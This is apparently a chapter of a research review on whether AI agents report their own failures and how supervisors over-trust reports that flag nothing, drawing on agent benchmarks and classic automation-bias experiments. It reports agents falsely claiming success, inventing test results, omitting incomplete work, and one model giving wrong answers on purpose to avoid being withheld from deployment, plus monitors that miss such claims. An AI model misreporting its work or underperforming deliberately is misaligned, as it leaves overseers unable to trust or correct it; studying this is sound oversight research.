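When the behaviour did occur, the researchers count only a clear admission as a good confession. By that standard, a newer version of the training improved recall on most tests, mainly by turning "unsure" answers into clear admissions. It made little difference when there was nothing to confess, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from the model confessing to everything.

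On one test, recall appeared to fall. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers to stay below that score. After training, it often reported that it had given wrong answers but did not give the reason. That counts as a flag for a supervisor who only wants to know whether the answers are right, but not for someone studying the model's motives.

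A confession also responds to set questions, and Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer honestly about a problem it is asked about without mentioning one that nobody thought to ask about. Training a model to admit failure in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will do so in another. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier rewarded models for admitting that they could not complete impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that, admitted only 14 of their 219 incomplete runs in the file reviews, a recall of 6.4%. No one had asked them for a confession, so those runs don't test whether a separate report would have disclosed more of the failures.

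### Wrong results in customer service and everyday apps

Advani looked at results rather than how the agents worked, mostly in tau2-bench, a simulation in which an AI plays a customer and the agent changes flights, handles returns or fixes a phone. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations (17.5%), judged by the final state of the system.

Advani sorted the failed conversations by searching the agent's last message for typical phrases. A message with words like "successfully" or "all set" counted as a false success, and one with words like "unable", or one that passed the customer to a human, counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds or neither counted as ambiguous. There were 753 honest failures, 616 false successes and 361 ambiguous cases. A person who read 200 of the messages agreed with the automatic label on 91.5% of them.

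Recall was therefore 43.5% if only the honest failures count as flags. Assuming that no successful conversation ended with a flag, the chance of failure is 17.5% overall and 10.7% when the agent flags nothing. If the ambiguous messages also count as flags, recall is 64.4% and the chance of failure without a flag is 7.0%. The assumption is a bit shaky because an agent that correctly passes a customer to a human will use much the same words as one that has given up.

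The three kinds of customer service also differ widely, which the average doesn't show. This table again counts ambiguous messages as silence and assumes no false flags.

| | Failure rate | Reporting recall | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 22% | 38% | 15% |
| Retail | 22% | 28% | 17% |
| Telecom | 11% | 79% | 2.5% |

In the telecom tasks, both the simulated customer and the agent can inspect and change the system, whereas in the other two settings only the agent can. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work may well stop the agent from claiming that it does. Advani suggests this explanation tentatively, since telecom is the only one of the three settings with this feature and also differs from the others in further ways.

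How often an agent falsely claims success also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in the failed conversations it used that reasoning to explain why its action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani also used AppWorld, a set of tasks in apps such as email, payments and music. Here the agent records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so there is no need to interpret its wording. Excluding the designs that always recorded "success", agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failures (75.8%), so recall, the share of failures flagged, was 24.2%. Advani gives no matching count of successful runs, but if 30% of runs failed and there were no false flags, a recorded "success" would lower the chance of failure only from 30% to 24.5%. The models were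 GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the exact figure is weak evidence about current agents.

Agents sometimes flag a larger share of their failures on harder tasks. In AppWorld, they flagged 11.8% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 29.9% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely recorded success had typically made fewer calls to the apps than agents that admitted failure, which suggests that they stopped too soon to discover the problem.

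Advani tested whether a second AI could pick out the false successes by reading the whole conversation, using five models and five sets of instructions on the customer-service tasks. Given one false success and one real one, the judges rated the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving them the full specification of the task didn't help.

The judges tended to rate conversations in which the agent admitted failing as more likely failures than those in which it falsely claimed success, because they gave too much weight to confident closing words. A supervisor who adds such a judge as a safeguard will therefore get warnings mostly about failures the agent has already flagged.

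Advani got better results from a much simpler program, trained to recognise combinations of words that were common in false successes. When each method could flag 10% of the conversations for human review, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the program's warnings were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when trained on airline conversations and used on retail ones, or vice versa.

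### False claims in real coding sessions

All of these results come from tests. To study real work, Yang and colleagues used *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. They picked sessions at random, took one report from each, and compared every claim in it with the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

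The 37.24% figure is worrying, but it is a share of all reports, not a recall. It can't be used in the formula because there is no separate count of failed runs. It can also include jobs that succeeded. In one case, the agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button, and some developers would accept that as finished work. An agent that left out a failure without making a false claim, however, would not add to the figure. Yang and colleagues also caution that the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection.

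An AI judge read 8,600 real coding sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, and found that agents had severely misrepresented their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, a far lower figure than the other result from that collection. A false claim counted as severe if the agent had blatantly misled the user, for instance by inventing test results, or if the claim concealed something serious, such as untested code that was already in live use. The judge was not supposed to count a claim as severe merely because the agent had misread its evidence, and a second model challenged each severe verdict. The two results can both be right, because small false claims seem to be common in these reports and severe ones rare.

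Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which checks each claim in a report against the agent's record. It uses GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than any of Advani's judges. FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its warnings were correct. When they gave the same model the same record and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its warnings were correct.

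FaithDetector did far better, it seems, than the judges in the customer-service tasks, but they had different jobs. FaithDetector checks whether the agent's records support a claim, and people had decided the correct answers by reading those same records. Advani's judges had to work out whether the task had succeeded, which the conversation may not reveal. FaithDetector's designers also labelled the claims themselves, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share some errors. Like any check on claims, the detector can't catch what the agent leaves out.

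### Why the figures differ so much

The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. OpenAI's 4.4% is a share of all answers, while the 80.4% for file reviews is the share of incomplete reviews in which the agent did not admit the review was incomplete. The figures comparable to OpenAI's are 54.6% for the file reviews (622 silent failures in 1,140 runs) and 9.9% for Advani's customer-service conversations. A large difference remains, but much of it reflects how often the agents failed rather than how often they kept quiet about it.

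How often agents flag failures also depends on what they can see. In a small test of browser agents, two models each attempted four simple web tasks 20 times. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success. Another five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion. No run ended with a reported failure, so the absence of a flag didn't help show whether a run had succeeded. Every unflagged run succeeded on the login task, while 39 of 40 failed on a task with changing page controls, but a reader could not have distinguished the two from the agents' reports.

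Then the tester deliberately broke the login task by deleting the cookies and reloading the page halfway through, which sent the agent back to the login screen. One of the models reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. This is one person's test on a handful of tasks, and nobody else has repeated it, so the exact rates don't mean much. Still, the same model had a recall of zero in one case and 90% in the other, and the obvious difference is that in the second case it could plainly see the failure.

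The other results mostly fit this pattern. A model that writes "(12)" after a sentence it hasn't counted can see the trick in its own output when asked about it. A telecom customer whose phone still doesn't work can tell the agent so. By contrast, an agent that misreads a proof gets no error message. The unopened files fit less well, because the agents' records show which ones they skipped. The agents would have had to compare those records with the list of files before writing their reports, and they either didn't do this or didn't mention what they found.

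The agents were also asked for different things. OpenAI's model had to assess each requirement, the file reviewers had to describe how they had approached the review, and many of the developers in *SWE-chat* presumably never asked about problems. More specific questions may well lead agents to flag more problems, but these studies can't confirm it because the models, tasks and training also differed.

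Finally, the researchers chose tasks likely to produce the behaviour they were studying: OpenAI wanted misbehaviour to confess to, and Smyth and colleagues wanted reviews long enough for agents to cut corners. That suits an experiment, but the rate and mix of failures are both unlikely to match those in a given supervisor's work.

Using a recall figure from one of these studies for a different job is therefore risky. If an agent fails in 30% of its runs and raises false flags in 5% of its successful ones, 26.6% of the runs it didn't flag would be failures at the recall found in the file reviews, but only 8.7% at the recall found in the telecom tasks. A supervisor who hasn't measured recall on the job at hand has little basis for choosing between these figures.

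## What automation research shows about missing warnings

Silence may also make the supervisor check less carefully. In the logging job, a developer with no summary might open all 15 files, while one whose summary flags nothing might open three. Psychologists were studying this behaviour long before AI agents existed, mostly in people who used cockpit instruments, hospital software and other systems that raise an alarm when something is wrong.

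*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the usual definition of automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue, such as an alert, instead of looking carefully for information and thinking it through. This can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not warn of it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong warning or instruction even though other information contradicts it.

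A developer who accepts the logging change without noticing the missing call has made an omission error only if they missed it because the summary didn't mention it. Some developers would have missed the call anyway, so an experiment needs a comparison group that does the same job with no aid.

### Reliance and compliance

People can trust the same alarm in different ways. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review research by Meyer and others that treats reliance and compliance as separate behaviours. Reliance is taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, and compliance is acting on a warning when it comes.

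Accepting a report that flags nothing is therefore a form of reliance. A supervisor who investigates every flag within the hour has strong compliance, but this doesn't show what they do when there are no flags.

Reliance and compliance fall in response to different mistakes. In the studies that Drnec and colleagues review, including work by Dixon and Wickens, people who see an aid miss problems start to monitor it more closely, so they rely on it less. False alarms reduce compliance because people start checking each alarm before they act on it. For an AI agent, low reporting recall should make a supervisor less willing to accept silent runs, and a high false-flag rate should make them slower to act on flags.

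The split is only partial. Researchers describe an alarm by its positive predictive value, the chance that there is a problem when it sounds, and its negative predictive value, the chance that there is none when it stays quiet. The negative value is one minus the residual failure rate. Drnec and colleagues report that Meyer's group found the positive value also affects reliance, but only when it is below 0.75. People with such an alarm spent too much time monitoring.

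In the first worked example, 81% of the runs the agent flags have failed (a positive predictive value of 0.81). If it flagged 20% of its successful runs instead of 5%, that share would drop to 52%. A supervisor who reacted as people did in that research would then check unflagged runs much more often, even though those runs would be only slightly more likely to have failed.

Asking supervisors how much they trust an agent is a poor way to predict how they will behave. Drnec and colleagues cite cases of people who reported high trust in a system but chose to do the job by hand, and of others who reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly when they were busy.

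### Missed events in a simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on omission errors in 1999, as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same study. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

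Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The other half had to spot them by watching the map and gauges. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events over the eight flights. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the instruments were always accurate.

The students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events (3%), while those with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy, and only 59% fits the group's total score.) The scoring was also generous, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

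The students missed these events even though they expected the aid to miss some. On average, they believed it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events, with a correlation of 0.44. So a supervisor could sincerely say that an agent often overlooks its own mistakes and still fail to check for those mistakes.

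The aided students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for the others, because they did much better on the events that the aid announced correctly. The aid did harm mainly on the few events that it missed or got wrong. The results were therefore less damning than Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) suggested when it said they should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

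In a second experiment, Skitka tried to reduce the errors. This time all the students had the aid, and 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Some learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others that they *must*. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, including by watching the instruments when the aid had announced nothing. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

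None of this had a significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Teaching people about the two errors did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, so the training affected only what people did when the aid gave an instruction. The word "Verify" didn't help with omissions because it appeared alongside the aid's messages, and when the aid missed an event there was no message.

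### Steady and varying reliability

Someone who uses an aid for an hour has time to learn how often it misses things. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments in which a total of forty people used a flight simulation with an automated system that monitored for malfunctions. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions for some people, and a share that switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than people with the variable one.

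*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes one such experiment more fully. Twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored four meters. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. When the system detected one, a red light came on and the system corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. The experiment therefore tested whether people noticed faults when the system gave no warning and also displayed an "OK" signal that was sometimes false.

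The steady system caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some people and 9 for others. The varying system alternated between those two levels. People with the varying system were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with a steady system did significantly worse in every block after the first. When the experimenters switched off the automated monitoring for the last 20 minutes, people who had used a steady system improved but still did worse than those who had used the varying one.

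It made no significant difference whether the steady system missed two malfunctions in each block or seven. This is surprising because people whose system missed seven had much more reason to watch the meters. But the subgroups were small, about six people each if divided evenly, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite another study in which people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who monitored by hand.

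In the 1993 paper, however, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and the system's reliability made no difference. They could evidently read the meters well enough, but they seem to have looked at them less when they had other work to do. Merritt and colleagues describe eye-tracking studies that support this, in which people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. Moving that display to the centre of the screen didn't solve the problem.

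### Prescriptions and mammograms

Lyell and colleagues tested for the same errors in a job people do at their own pace. They gave 120 medical students in their last two years of training descriptions of nine patients, each with a list of drugs to prescribe. One drug on each list was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist had rated all nine prescribing errors as at least significant and one as potentially lethal. The prescribing software included a good drug reference.

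Each student worked through three cases with no automated checking, three in which the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug, and three in which it gave no warning about that drug but wrongly warned about a safe one. This table shows the share of cases in which students missed the dangerous drug.

| Type of case | No automated checks | Correct warning | No warning about the dangerous drug |
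|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| All cases | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |

Lyell and colleagues write that students missed "28.7% more" errors when the software failed to warn them. This is a difference in percentage points, from 49.1% without the software to 77.8% when it gave no warning. In relative terms, the students missed 58% more. Because they missed almost half of the errors unaided, most of their misses when the software gave no warning would probably have happened without it.

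The students had instructions to double-check every time, because the warnings were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect". But when active, the software missed the dangerous drug in half of the cases. Students who believed the description had good reason to rely on the software, so the misleading description may explain part of the result. A student who had just dealt with the false warning may also have felt that the problem with that patient was solved, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the missing warning.

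Reading mammograms is even closer to reviewing finished work. Software marks the places on an X-ray that might be cancer, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient. The reader is supposed to examine the whole image, including the unmarked parts. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied what readers decided when the software had not marked a cancer. Lyell and colleagues count the study among the evidence for omission errors in medicine. Alberdi et al. later used this kind of cancer detection as a case study in how such errors happen.

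The mammogram example is relevant because the reader has the image in view the whole time. Lyell and colleagues mention other studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still made the error, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Similarly, a developer could read a summary that mentions no problems, open the fifteenth file, see that the new function is there, and not notice that nothing calls it.

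### Unmarked headlines

Most of these experiments involve a person with too much to watch. Two lines of research outside automation suggest that people can also misread a missing warning when they have nothing else to do.

Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when a website attaches warnings to some false news headlines but not to others, people consider the headlines without warnings more believable. They called this the implied truth effect. A reader who knows that somebody is marking false stories may assume that an unmarked story has passed the check, when nobody has looked at it.

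When some false headlines carry warnings, it is reasonable to believe the unmarked ones somewhat more. Suppose that 40 of 100 headlines are false and that fact-checkers mark 20 of those. Of the 80 unmarked headlines, 20 are false, so the chance that an unmarked headline is true rises from 60% to 75%. But the 20 false headlines that the fact-checkers missed gain as much credibility as the true ones. Similarly, if an agent flags half of its failures, its supervisor has more reason to believe in the runs without a flag as a group, so the failures it missed also become more credible.

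The same problem may affect newer tools. Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, built a browser extension in which a language model highlights faulty arguments in online comments. The model was right 84% of the time on average. They list the implied truth effect among the ways the tool could backfire, since readers might take a comment without highlights to be sound, but they don't measure it.

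### Withheld information

The other line of research, from economics, begins with a theory that people should be extremely suspicious of silence. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average product, they will pay 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 will therefore prove their quality. That leaves only products of quality 1, 2 and 3 among the silent sellers, so buyers should pay 2. The seller with a 3 then does better by proving it, which lowers the average among silent sellers to 1.5, so the seller with a 2 proves it too. Economists call this process unravelling. It leaves only the worst product among the silent sellers, so buyers should treat silence as proof of the lowest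 quality.

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the prediction in laboratory experiments where one person knew a number and could reveal it to another person or withhold it. The receivers were not suspicious enough, because they guessed that withheld numbers were higher than they were.

The theory fails because the receiver has to work out which senders would speak, then what their speaking implies about the others, and so on down to the senders with the worst results. If receivers stop after a step or two, senders with poor results gain by saying nothing. If buyers in the example pay 2 for a product of unstated quality, a seller with a 1 gains by staying silent and a seller with a 2 loses nothing. The buyers then pay 2 for products worth only 1.5 on average.

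An AI agent's report meets few of the theory's conditions. The theory assumes that the sender knows the truth, but an agent may fail without detecting it. It also assumes that the sender can't lie, but agents sometimes falsely claim success. Most importantly, unravelling works because good sellers can distinguish themselves by proving their quality. If a report can only flag problems, a successful agent has nothing to add, and its report looks the same as one from an agent that failed without flagging it. In that case, a reader would be as wrong to assume failure as to assume success.

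Suspicion is more appropriate when success is easy to prove. If an agent could easily have attached the output of a test run, and usually does when the tests pass, a report without that output deserves suspicion. The experiments suggest that supervisors will not be suspicious enough.

### When checking less is the right choice

A supervisor who checks less after a report that mentions no problems isn't necessarily making a mistake. Warning systems are meant to free people to attend to other things. An alarm would be of little use to an airline if pilots still had to watch the gauges as closely as before.

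Moray and Inagaki argue that researchers can't call people complacent simply because they missed something. Researchers have to compare how often people checked with how often they should have checked. Merritt and colleagues similarly argue that it is circular to say complacency caused a miss when the miss is the only evidence of complacency.

The right amount of checking depends on how much time it takes and how much it saves. Suppose a check takes half an hour and finds 80% of failures, and accepting a failed run wastes five hours later. Checking a failed run then saves four hours on average, so a check is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 0.5/4, or 12.5%.

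Suppose an agent fails on 30% of its runs and wrongly flags 5% of its successful ones. If it flags 50% of its failures, 18.4% of its unflagged runs are failures, and the supervisor should check every unflagged run. If it flags 80% of its failures, that share falls to 8.3%, and the supervisor should accept every unflagged run. In the second case, 1,000 runs would include 725 unflagged ones, 60 of which failed. Checking all 725 would take about 363 hours and save 240 hours, so accepting them is the correct decision, even though each missed failure will look like carelessness to whoever discovers it.

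In Skitka's first study, the students with the aid appear to have given up some vigilance and got little in return. They may have watched the gauges less so that they could concentrate on steering, but they did not steer significantly better than the students without the aid. They also found the experiment just as difficult and reported the same effort. However, a study of 80 people could miss a modest improvement in steering.

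People in the 1992 experiment also don't seem to have checked the system sensibly. If they had adjusted to how often it failed, they would have watched it most closely when it always missed seven of 16 malfunctions, least closely when it always missed two, and somewhere in between when it alternated between the two rates. Instead, the people with the alternating system did best, and the other two groups did about equally badly. People seem to have responded more to whether the failure rate was changing than to how high it was. That would be a poor way to decide how closely to check an agent that fails silently at a steady 20%.

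Both experiments used laboratory tasks, and neither set of researchers worked out the best rate of checking for them. The results support a modest criticism, that people are right to check less when an aid is good but don't adjust very accurately to how good it is.

### Later evidence and studies of AI advice

The basic effect has held up well. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that it occurs in both beginners and experts, and in both individuals and teams. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which fits Skitka's failure to reduce omission errors. Seven years later, Lyell and colleagues wrote that attempts to counter the bias had achieved little.

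But Lyell and colleagues note that people show the effect in some jobs they do without competing tasks and not in others. They suspect the difference depends on how hard it is to verify the aid's output. When they tested a similar idea, interruptions and longer patient histories made no difference to the errors, perhaps because the long cases were not really harder. Students who had no automated checks missed about as many errors in the long cases as in the short ones.

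Studies of algorithmic advice are more mixed. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describe an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no general automation bias. People followed an algorithm's negative advice mainly when it concerned an ethnic minority they might already stereotype negatively. In the 2024 study, 260 people chose job applicants using an algorithm's scores, which were biased in one version. About 60% of the people given the biased scores said they had not noticed the bias. That group still changed more scores than people given fair ones, so some people corrected the algorithm's mistakes without recognising the pattern behind them.

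*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which correct AI recommendations made clinicians more accurate and incorrect ones made them less accurate. It also reports that doctors who had used AI to find growths during colonoscopies found fewer when they went back to working without it. If the same happens to code reviewers, relying on the absence of warnings from an agent may gradually make them worse at the checks they still do.

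The hiring study and the clinical experiment both tested how people respond to wrong advice, which is closer to compliance than to reliance. So neither shows how people react when a modern AI system should have warned them and didn't. The simulated flights and prescriptions are better evidence of that, even though their technology is much older or simpler.

### From alarms to agents that report on their own work

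Unlike a cockpit alarm, which monitors a gauge the pilot can also read, an AI agent reports on its own work. One misunderstanding can therefore cause both the failure and the missing flag. For example, an agent that mistakenly treats defining the logging function as enough to switch a file over will leave out the call and report no problem. In the simulated flights, the experimenters chose which events the aid would miss, whereas an agent's silent failures will tend to be in work it has misunderstood. A supervisor who starts from the agent's explanation of that work is likely to be misled too.

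Checking an agent's work also takes more effort. The students in the flight simulator only had to glance at a gauge, and the medical students could open a drug reference, yet many of them still missed the problem. A developer may need an hour to check a long run properly, so relying on the lack of a warning is more tempting and more often sensible.

Other differences favour the supervisor. People in the simulator had ten seconds to respond while they were steering, but a developer can take time to read a finished change. If people catch failures well when monitoring is their only task, a developer who sets aside time to review one agent's work may do better than the students did. A developer who runs five agents and writes code in between is closer to the conditions in which people did badly. How much supervisors of real agents check work when the agent reports no problems would have to be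 measured separately.

The most troubling difference is in what supervisors learn from experience. People rely on an aid less after they see it miss something. In the simulator, anyone who looked at the meter could see a missed malfunction. In a software project, a silent failure may go unnoticed for weeks, and the developer who finds it may not connect it with the agent's report. False flags are much easier to notice because a flag prompts the supervisor to investigate.

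Suppose the supervisor of the agent with 50% recall investigates every flag and thoroughly checks one in ten silent runs. Over 1,000 runs, the supervisor will find all 35 false flags but only about 15 of the 150 silent failures. The agent's main fault will seem to be raising too many flags, when it fails silently more than four times as often as it raises a false flag. The supervisor would naturally take its flags less seriously and keep trusting its silent runs, or even ask it for fewer warnings.

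## How people review AI agents that report no problem

Someone who reviews an AI agent's work usually has more time than a pilot watching a gauge, and can read the work itself. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people use these advantages by having 36 programmers review code from an AI agent. Some of the code had errors, and nothing on the screen indicated that it was wrong.

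### Code that passed its checks

Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that adds up what each member owes. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before submitting a function, they had to run automatic checks on it and get a pass. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and that a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

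The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. In the billing task, for example, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a timetable task, it merged two classes if one started when the other ended.

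Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One participant's last task produced no usable result.) In the other 43 cases they handed over wrong code, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had not, at 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first three tasks and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the last three.

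Time spent distinguished the two groups much better. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so another five minutes would not necessarily have led to a fix on the other tasks. Time also mattered less than the kind of defect. Participants spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task (8.7 minutes against 6.1), but only one of 12 fixed the timetable defect, while nine of 12 fixed the billing one.

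People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better sign of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. But people who generally rated their checking highly did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. A supervisor might therefore learn much more by asking a reviewer "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" than by asking "Are you sure it works?"

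### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the required checks. In 40 they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed it in two more cases by other means, once by reading the code directly. The defect remained unfixed in the other 43.

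| What happened in the review | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In two thirds of the misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. The billing function shows why general checks were so weak. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the refund error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. The reviewer had to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and see that the total wasn't zero. To think of that test, they needed to know that the code might mishandle refunds.

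One participant ran the test cases and the required checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, so they ran that test, and it failed.

Some participants left the checking to the agent, asking it to "check" its code or write tests. This can work if the reviewer understands what the tests cover, but an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

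Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated multi-step jobs to AI agents didn't catch noticeably more defects than people who seldom did.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified the visible failures, but don't give a resolution rate for them. Such a rate would be hard to compare with the 39% for silent defects, because participants couldn't move on until the checks passed and the faults were crude, such as a function that returned nothing.

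A visible failure may also have made people check the agent's work more carefully, but only for the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after the failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

That is still thin evidence, because the second group had only six people. The reported overall rate for silent defects after a visible failure also corresponds to 14 successes, but the two groups add up to 13. One more success would double the rate in the group of 11 cases.

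Overall, people fixed 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure and 39% of those that came before one. This comparison can't rule out a short-lived effect. The tasks came in two rounds of three, and both rounds used the same order of conditions, so half of the "before" cases were in the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

If the effect is real, supervisors will seldom benefit from it. In the earlier example, the agent flags 185 of 1,000 runs. If the flagged runs are scattered at random, fewer than one in five silent runs will come straight after a flagged one. Most will follow another silent run, when supervisors seem least likely to look closely.

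### A passed check and a silent report

The participants were reassured by a passed check, whereas a supervisor reading a report that mentions no problems is reassured by the agent's own account. People might trust an automatic check more than an agent's word, or they might find a fluent summary more convincing. This experiment can't show which, because the researchers didn't vary what the agent reported about its work.

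It also can't show how many defects people missed because the checks passed, since nobody reviewed the same defective code without a passing result. In the prescribing experiment, medical students missed almost half of the dangerous drugs when they had no software to rely on, and some of these programmers would probably have missed the refund error unaided too.

A direct test would be to give the same defective code to three groups of reviewers. The first group would get a report in which the agent flags a doubt about the refunds, the second a report that flags nothing, and the third no report. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether a report that flags nothing makes people check less, and comparing the first and second would show how much a flag helps.

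The 39% figure also depends heavily on the six defects the researchers chose. Leaving out the timetable task would raise it to 46%, and leaving out the billing task would lower it to 32%. The functions were short and nothing depended on them. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would get more checking. But the participants knew researchers were recording them and had just read a warning about the checks, so they may have been more careful than usual.

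### Trust when nobody learns the result

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the next three, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They mostly became better at recognising a defect when the evidence was in front of them. The amount of checking hardly changed, with some extra checking in about 91% of cases in both rounds. One participant, who had felt sure of all three tasks but failed one, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement, but learning the results could well have helped.

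A supervisor who accepts a silent failure often gets no correction. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared what people learn about an AI adviser when they see the correct answers and when they don't. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The researchers then measured how often it talked students out of their own answer to the fifth question.

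The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each discussion, but another 128 in the second did not. This table shows how often the students adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
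| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students didn't have the correct answers, they trusted a chatbot equally whether it had been wrong four times out of four or never. When they had the answers, they trusted the inaccurate chatbot less, but it still persuaded most of them.

Those percentages are high partly because each student had felt unsure about the fifth question. A third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each student had answered correctly and very confidently, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose who would see the correct answers, which makes the comparison fairer. Among students who discussed the questions with the chatbot and saw the answers, 67% gave in if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among those who didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could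 easily be chance.

In these experiments, trust mostly started high rather than growing with each apparent success. Students who saw the correct answers came to rely less on a chatbot that was often wrong, while those who didn't see them showed no systematic change from one discussion to the next. A hidden failure may therefore do harm by leaving the supervisor's initial trust intact.

Students without the answers were somewhat suspicious. On a seven-point scale of how often the chatbot had been wrong, they rated the always-wrong chatbot 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. But they followed both equally often, much as the students in the flight simulator relied on an aid they expected to miss events.

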